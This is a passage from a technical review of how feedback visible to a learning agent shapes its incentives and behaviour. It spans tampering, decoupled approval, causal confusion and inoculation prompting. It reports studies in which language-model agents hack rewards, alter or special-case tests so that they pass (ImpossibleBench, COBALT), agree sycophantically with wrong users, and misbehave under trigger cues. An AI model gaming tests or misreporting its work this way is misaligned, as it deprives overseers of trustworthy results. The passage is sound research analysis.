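An agent that gains nothing by misleading the critic may still have no reason to avoid doing so. If a forward move happened to mislead her without reducing the agent's reward, an optimal agent might take it as readily as an honest forward move.

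When part of the state is hidden, the agent does gain by influencing the critic, but only by making her more informative. Getting her to write praise would not increase its return. In the tiger problem, the agent can get a return of 6.16 with a hint that is right 85% of the time, and 10 with one that is always right. It should therefore give up as much as 3.84 to make the critic reliable, for example by opening a window so that she can see behind the doors.

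### Causal diagrams of the same incentives

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) reach the same division using causal influence diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. These diagrams have an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it directly affects, and mark which quantities the agent observes, chooses and tries to maximise. An agent can gain by influencing a quantity only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that quantity to its reward. If every chain from that quantity to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain only by making the quantity more informative.

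Everitt and colleagues apply this to an agent that learns the intended reward from data provided by a user. They assume that the data do not affect the world directly, reveal nothing about how states change, and do not enter the reward. These assumptions are close to the first two of the three conditions. The agent still has an incentive to get better data, because the intended reward is hidden from it. An agent that sees everything relevant to its choice lacks even this incentive.

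A fitness example in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows why. A program recommends how many calories a person should eat. It observes a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count alone. The program would benefit from a more accurate step counter but not from a better estimate, because the estimate adds nothing to the count. Feedback in a fully observed task is like the estimate. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that the diagram test for useful observations can't be improved using the diagram alone, at least for a single decision.

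A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. An incentive to get better information can also lead an agent to do harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn her preferences.

Keeping feedback out of the reward also doesn't protect the task reward from tampering. In one grid world, the agent should gather diamonds and leave rocks alone, but it can step on tiles that change how much reward each gives. An agent that maximises the reward it observes uses the tiles to make both valuable, then collects both.

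### Approval for an action the agent didn't take

Sometimes a designer must train on approval because no other reward is available. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this without rewarding the agent for corrupting that approval. At each step, the policy samples two actions independently. The agent takes one and asks the critic about the other, and training uses the answer to adjust only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

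Suppose the agent is equally likely to go forward, which the critic rates 1, or to tamper, which she rates 0. Tampering adds 5 to the next rating the agent receives. In ordinary training, going forward earns a rating of 1 and tampering earns 5, so training favours tampering. With decoupling, the rating for "forward" is 1 half the time and 6 half the time, depending on which action the agent took, for an average of 3.5. The rating for "tamper" is 0 or 5, for an average of 2.5. Going forward now averages 1 more than tampering, the same difference as in the critic's own ratings.

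In general, let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(s, k) the critic's honest rating and c the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last factor is zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. We can split off E[c] only if c doesn't depend on k. The proof therefore covers an agent that gets the critic to rate everything more generously, but not one that persuades her that turning back at s1 is wise. In the second case, her rating would rise only for turning back, and training would push the agent toward doing so.

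Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where the agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor represented the feedback, so the agent could corrupt it by moving a block. The approval came from a network that had learned the task from the true reward.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
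| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidents. The better decoupled agent did no worse. But much of the improvement came before decoupling. Agents trained on approval maximise only the rating of the current step, so they have no reason to prepare a later opportunity to tamper. The detector caught nearly all tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks in ways the detector missed.

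### When the judge reads the feedback

Feedback in the observation can enter the reward by accident. In much current training, a language model supplies the reward by judging what another model wrote. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists this practice among the three main sources of reward. If the judge scores the whole transcript, including a critic's remarks, the reward depends on f and the first of the three conditions fails, even though nobody added a bonus.

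Suppose a judge scores each answer at its true quality, plus an extra b if the transcript contains praise from the critic. A careful answer has a quality of 0.8 and wins praise 20% of the time. An answer written to please the critic has a quality of 0.6 and wins praise 90% of the time. The careful answer scores 0.8 + 0.2b on average and the pleasing one 0.6 + 0.9b. As with the earlier bonus, the agent gains by winning approval, here whenever b exceeds about 0.29.

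Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less reason to corrupt observations that its reward function also uses, because the agent needs them itself. This offers little protection here, since the agent can add a line of praise to the transcript without erasing anything it needs.

The obvious fix is to show the judge only the question and the final answer. The feedback can still affect the score by improving the answer, as intended. A designer should also check whether the answer repeats the praise ("as the reviewer confirmed, ..."), because the agent may have quoted the critic's remarks there. Scoring a sample of answers with and without showing the judge the earlier feedback would reveal how much the judge relies on it.

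### Feedback that becomes the goal

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison without any training. Over five rounds, one copy of a language model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) edited a college application essay, and another copy graded it and suggested improvements. The researchers started with 23 essays written by people and hired 23 annotators to grade the results on the same 1 to 10 scale the model used. Three annotators graded each essay, and none saw two versions of the same one.

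With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A second judge, the same model without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so a general bias toward machine-written essays can't explain the gap. The gap appeared when author and judge had the same number of earlier rounds in context, and was no longer statistically significant when one had more than the other. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads both copies to misinterpret the grading criteria in the same way. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

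This is in-context reward hacking, which arises while a model is in use and its weights stay fixed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, attributes it to models adapting their outputs to feedback over several turns. In 2024, a separate group led by Alexander Pan studied a related effect in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. Toxicity was a side effect that the engagement score left out, whereas in the essay study a judge and people applied the same criteria.

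Stronger models still do this when the feedback is wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs and revise them for eight rounds, showing them one failed test each time. For 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected results of two visible tests, so a correct program failed both. They judged the programs by hidden tests, which were all correct. The feedback was therefore only in the observation, and following the wrong tests could not improve the score.

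| Programs that passed the hidden tests | First attempt | After one round | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| The same, with wrong tests included in training | 47.7% | 50.6% | 50.5% |

GPT-5 often undid the damage when the next round showed it a correct test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to accumulate errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from round to round on the same kind of problem when the tests were correct. Both models date from 2025, so these results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

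A model that changes a correct program to satisfy a wrong test may be treating the test as correct. Tests usually are, and the model cannot tell that someone swapped the results. This would be a mistake about the task, which is different from treating the test as the goal. The most common failure fits this explanation. In most models, 40% to 70% of the bad revisions solved a different problem from the one described, as if the model had inferred that it had misread the description.

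Other revisions are harder to excuse. Some only added a special case for the failed test. In Qwen3 8B, reinforcement learning raised the number of these from 73 to 435, and the number of all bad revisions from 229 to 855. Chen and colleagues count a revision only if the program also passes all the correct visible tests, so the count could rise simply because the model became more capable. But the share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose only from 38.7% to 47.0%, far too little to explain the nearly fourfold increase in bad revisions.

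*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating in a way that largely rules out honest mistakes. It gives coding agents tests that contradict the written description, with instructions that the description takes priority, and counts every pass as cheating. In one version, two tests contradict each other, so an agent can't pass both just by misunderstanding what the program should do. GPT-5 passed 54% of the time in this version on realistic tasks with many files. When only one test was wrong, it passed 76% of the time on these tasks and 2.9% of the time on short, self-contained problems. Some agents altered the tests, and others wrote code that satisfied the tests without doing what the description asked.

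Nobody was training these agents, so passing the tests earned them no reward. They still pursued a passing result, probably because passing tests had earned reward in their earlier training, though the experiment doesn't examine the cause.

Small changes to the context had large effects. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the realistic tasks, stricter instructions lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent stop and ask a person for help lowered it to 9%, though this option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

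Removing the feedback also reduces cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating almost disappeared, but the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks. Agents can use test results both to correct their work and to figure out what to fake. Letting them resubmit after seeing which tests failed raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

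Chen and colleagues kept the feedback but trained the model not to always follow it, by adding several thousand examples with wrong tests to the training data. The hidden tests continued to set the reward. The number of bad revisions by Qwen3 8B fell from 855 to 85, and its programs improved over the rounds even when some tests were wrong. They suspect that the model also became slower to accept good feedback on unfamiliar problems. On a separate set of problems with correct tests, its final score was 37.4% instead of 38.0%, a difference of about one problem in 175.

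## Why an unchanged optimum can still give changed behaviour

The wrong tests in Chen and colleagues' training data changed how their model responded to feedback, even though the reward came from the same hidden tests throughout. The theorems can't explain this change because they describe only optimal policies. Two policies can earn the same return in training and behave very differently afterwards.

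Suppose the hint in the three-state task is always "forward" during training. A policy that uses the state and a policy that follows the hint both earn 0.9. If a new critic then gives the hint "stay" at every step, the state-based policy still earns 0.9, but the hint-following policy earns −1.

Occasional wrong hints during training give an agent only a small incentive to ignore the hint. Ignoring it earns 0.9, while obeying it earns 0.895 if it is wrong at 1% of steps and 0.85 if it is wrong at 10%. The optimal policy ignores the hint in both cases, but a learner with noisy estimates may need many runs to detect the 0.005 difference in the first.

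### Copying what accompanies the right action

An imitation learner never receives a return, so it has even less information to learn from. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the network can see the dashboard, it can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When it drives by itself, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so the network doesn't brake either. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

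De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in five simulated tasks: MountainCar (a car must climb out of a valley), Hopper (a hopping robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of imitators on the same demonstrations. One imitator saw the expert's previous action as part of its observation, which in the Atari games was a small number in the corner of the screen. The other saw either random noise in place of the action or the original screen without the number.

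All the imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they hadn't trained on. But those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to act as well as the others, and some never did. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

Driving researchers had already seen similar results without planting a misleading input. In an experiment that de Haan and colleagues quote, an imitator that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, which is much the same as the latching effect that Choudhury and Sodhi describe.

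This is consistent with the earlier result that extra information can't lower the best attainable return. A policy that ignores the previous action was available to every imitator, but the training objective didn't favour it.

### What an agent's own trials can correct

De Haan and colleagues addressed this by letting the imitator act. They trained one network with randomly chosen inputs masked and told it which ones. They then ran it with different masks and used a regression to work out which inputs lowered the return. On MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen runs were enough to identify the misleading input and recover most of the lost performance. On Pong and UpNDown, the method matched an imitator trained without the extra input.

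Trials work here because a policy that copies its own last action does badly as soon as it acts alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same advantage, because an agent that waits for the brake light will crash and receive a lower return.

But trials can only correct a habit that lowers the agent's reward during training. Relying on a good critic's hint doesn't lower reward until the critic changes or leaves, which may happen after training has ended. A small loss of reward can also be hard to detect, as with the hint that is wrong 1% of the time.

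The evidence is mixed for generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards an agent for making its own runs resemble the demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues found that the extra input made no significant difference to GAIL on Hopper, though GAIL needed about 1,500 runs. On the Atari games, it never did better than chance. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) found that GAIL and the other standard methods failed when the observation contained misleading inputs, while a method that planned ahead before each action was much more robust.

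### Language models that trust advice or fail to use it

A language model can learn the same kind of confusion from training conversations. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on conversations in which a user proposes an answer to an arithmetic problem and asks whether it is correct. The user was right in every training example, so agreeing with the user and checking the arithmetic led to the same response. The model learned to praise and agree, and then confirmed wrong answers too.

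Larger models also follow bad advice. As described above, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often broke correct programs after seeing a wrong test. Their written reasoning may not show how much they rely on advice. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The model may have solved those puzzles without using the helpful hints. If it did use them, a designer reading its reasoning would have seen almost no sign of this when the advice was good.

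Models can also fail to benefit from correct feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The researchers compared the results with a target accuracy, the level a model would reach if it fully used all the good feedback.

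Every model levelled off below the target, usually after two to four rounds of fast improvement. On the AIME24 mathematics problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25% below the target. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8%. Detailed feedback did help. With it, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

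The failure is clearest on multiple-choice questions. An agent that never repeats a rejected answer must get a four-option question right by its fourth attempt, even if it knows nothing about the subject. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept choosing the same one or two options instead. When they sampled 25 answers at a time and discarded those already rejected, accuracy rose but stayed below the target.

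They then sorted the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong, with and without extended reasoning. Depending on the test, they attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these errors to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model didn't incorporate clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figures are based on few problems. The label may also include cases where a model accepts a correction but can't carry out the calculation. On a multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, no model exceeded 20% after ten attempts, which looks more like inability than resistance to feedback.

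Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between the failures and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also failed on different questions. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the shortfall may be quite different for the leading models of late 2026. Robots that follow commands still have a related problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) reports that models that control robots from images and text are largely insensitive to changes in the text, and that some ignore the instruction and act on the camera's viewpoint.

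### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Designers can also deliberately use context to affect what a model learns. In inoculation prompting, they add a request for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then remove it when the model is in use. They leave the training answers or the reward unchanged.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits when the prompts were unchanged. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered later questions in English, but still often in capitals. When the added prompt was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

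Their explanation is that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) puts this into a formula. Let π0(y | x, C) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to request x in context C, and let q(y | x) be the probability of that answer in the training signal. Training then acts like a reward of

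β log [q(y | x) / π0(y | x, C)],

where β is a constant. A prompt that makes the answer more likely raises the denominator, which lowers this implied reward.

Suppose all the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the prompt, the logarithm for Spanish is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. If the prompt raises this to 90%, the logarithm falls to ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. The prompt doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn to use them.

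Wichers and colleagues applied the method to reward hacking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model only on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its result. Their inoculation prompts asked for such programs. With two of the four prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the language C#, worked much worse.

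In another experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores in training and low scores in the test. This misleading pattern lowered accuracy, and the best prompt recovered most of the loss. This is causal confusion again, but here the designer counters it by describing the pattern in the prompt.

If the explanation is right, prompts that produce more of the unwanted behaviour before training should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts made Qwen 2 hack before training, yet they inoculated it. This model hadn't learned to follow instructions before the experiment, so the prompts may have started to work during training. The formula based on the original model doesn't predict that change.

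The method also works in reinforcement learning, where the reward still favours the hack. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the training prompt described a way to make a test always pass, and two models used it almost every time. When the researchers removed the description, the hacking almost disappeared. An optimal policy for that reward would keep hacking without the description. The models hacked less than the optimal policy would because they had learned to hack only when the prompt mentioned the loophole.

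*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites evidence that the method only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### Changing the prompt between writing and training

In recontextualization, a model generates an answer under one prompt and is trained on it under another. For example, the model can answer an ordinary request and then be trained on that answer as if it had responded to a request for misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues report that Azarbal and colleagues used this method in reinforcement learning in 2025 and found that it can reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards.

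The same operation can make a model worse if the prompts change in the other direction. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one wrong test each. They used a system prompt to encourage it to pass the tests even if that required special cases for the wrong ones, and it wrote such special cases 28% of the time. The researchers removed all those answers and trained the model on the remaining 146 honest ones without the system prompt.

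The model then hacked more often on new problems of the same kind, although every answer it had trained on was honest. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, the same answers made it hack less. The reasoning that came with the answers probably caused the increase. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. Without the system prompt to explain this interest in the tests, the model learned it as a general habit.

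The distillation methods do this on purpose when they train a model to produce, without a critique, answers that it wrote with one. Here, however, the extra context contained bad advice, and removing the bad answers did not remove its influence.

Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after training on the same answers, though still more than with the system prompt left in. Commenters on the post asked for a run without the reasoning, which would test the proposed cause directly. One also objected to the claim that the honest answers caused nearly as much hacking as normal training on hacks. The normal training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, so it was itself a kind of inoculation and a weak baseline.

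### Behaviour that returns with the right cue

A model that has learned to misbehave only under a certain prompt can misbehave again when a similar prompt appears. In *Conditional Misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, which can lead to harmful answers on unrelated topics. As remedies, they tested inoculation, mixing in harmless data, and adding harmless training afterwards. The table shows how often the models misbehaved with and without a cue from training. All rows are for GPT-4o except the last, which shows how often GPT-4.1 claimed to be Hitler after training on answers that matched his biography.

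| Training | Without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% when a question mentioned a fishing trip |
| 20% insecure programs, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% with an answer template that resembled code |
| Insecure programs, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% with the same template |
| Hitler's answers, with an inoculation prompt | At most 1% in seven of ten models | Almost 100% with that prompt |

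Without inoculation, the rate in the last row was 31%, so inoculation made the behaviour rarer in normal use but nearly certain under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Some models also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, so the size of this effect is hard to predict.

A model that trains on its own answers may be safer, because the prompt already accounts for what it wrote. When GPT-4.1 trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, the exact inoculation prompt brought back harmful answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Similar and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. But this remedy was not reliable across models, clearly helping DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

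Part of inoculation's success may have little to do with what the prompt requests. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a habit from spreading to conversations without that prompt. This effect can suppress good habits as well as bad ones. It can't fully explain inoculation's success, because unrelated instructions worked much worse in Wichers and colleagues' tests. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), prompts that requested the bad behaviour also did better than placebo prompts, and strong inoculation prompts lowered the rate of harmful answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

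*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduces the side effects by replacing the inoculation prompt with an ordinary one on clean examples that make up 5% of the data. On average across six tests, the models kept more of the wanted behaviours and showed fewer of the unwanted ones. Using many different ordinary prompts reduced the unwanted behaviours further.

Inoculation also requires the designer to know which behaviour to name, and small changes in wording matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement in Gemma, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" worked much less well. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training. Even when inoculation suppresses a habit, it may not teach a better one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) finds that inoculated models rarely correct a user's false claim.

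### More data, missing hints and flags

With feedback in the observation, more experience brings a learner with a small table closer to the optimum, provided that it keeps trying every action with every message. But more data of the same kind doesn't help if the hint and the right action always appear together in the data. The November 2026 paper on robots describes a network that could reproduce part of the correct output by copying its input. This shortcut solved the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data would remove it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that reward functions learned from people's preferences can also rely on the wrong features, even with large numbers of comparisons.

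The third row of Dubiński and colleagues' table is more encouraging. After 10,000 harmless chats, very little misbehaviour remained, even with the cue. Designers should still test with cues, because the model in the second row, which was trained on a mixture, looked safe without the template but gave harmful answers more than a fifth of the time with it.

Randomly removing the hint during training prepares the agent to act without it. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem gets a truthful hint in half of its training runs and none in the others. It learns to open a door immediately when it has a hint and to listen when it doesn't. If the hints stop, it still earns 5.16. But if they become random, it keeps following them and earns −45, because it never received a false hint in training.

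De Haan and colleagues' experiments support this distinction. As a comparison with their own method, they ran the network trained on randomly masked inputs with every input visible. This helped on MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown, but not on Pong or Enduro, and it did worse than choosing a mask by trial. The network had learned to act without the misleading input but still used it when it was available. Because the masks applied to all inputs, not only the misleading one, the test is weaker evidence about the effect of removing feedback alone.

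An availability flag like Jain and Grossmann's keeps the agent from mistaking a missing hint for a message. If the code 0 meant both "turn left" and "no hint", the agent would have to treat the two alike. De Haan and colleagues' network also received the mask as an input, which amounts to a flag for every part of the observation, but it still used the misleading input in two games. Neither experiment compared agents with and without flags, so how much a flag helps is still an open question. A flag also doesn't indicate whether the hint is right.

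To make an agent robust to bad advice, the designer has to include bad advice in training and let the task reward penalise the agent for following it. The best evidence is Chen and colleagues' experiment with wrong tests, in which this training prevented most of the bad revisions.

All these remedies help only if the optimum is worth reaching. In *Countdown-Code*, the reward favoured hacking, so a model closer to the optimum would have hacked under every prompt.

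### The same gap in reward shaping

Potential-based shaping also guarantees that the optimal policy is unchanged, but not that an agent will learn it. In the three-state task, if the potential is −5 at s1 and 0 elsewhere, going forward from s0 gives an immediate reward of −4.5, and going forward from s1 gives 1 + 5 = 6. The discounted total is −4.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 0.9, so finishing is still the best policy.

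Suppose a Q-learner starts with every Q-value at zero, has a learning rate of 0.1, and always picks the action with the highest value, going forward on ties. Without shaping, it finishes every run in two moves. With shaping, it finishes the first run, but its Q-value for going forward at s0 drops to −0.45. It then stays in s0 for 60 steps, until the value of staying falls below −0.45. It goes forward again, which lowers the value of going forward to −0.80, and the value of staying takes another 101 steps to reach that level. After the third attempt, the value of going forward is −1.07. The value of staying can never fall below −1, the return from staying forever, so the agent never leaves s0 again.

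The convergence result requires a learner to keep trying every action, which this learner doesn't do. With occasional random moves and a suitable learning rate, it would eventually learn to finish. But a designer who stopped training before then would have an agent that stands still, even though the shaping left the task's optimal policy unchanged.
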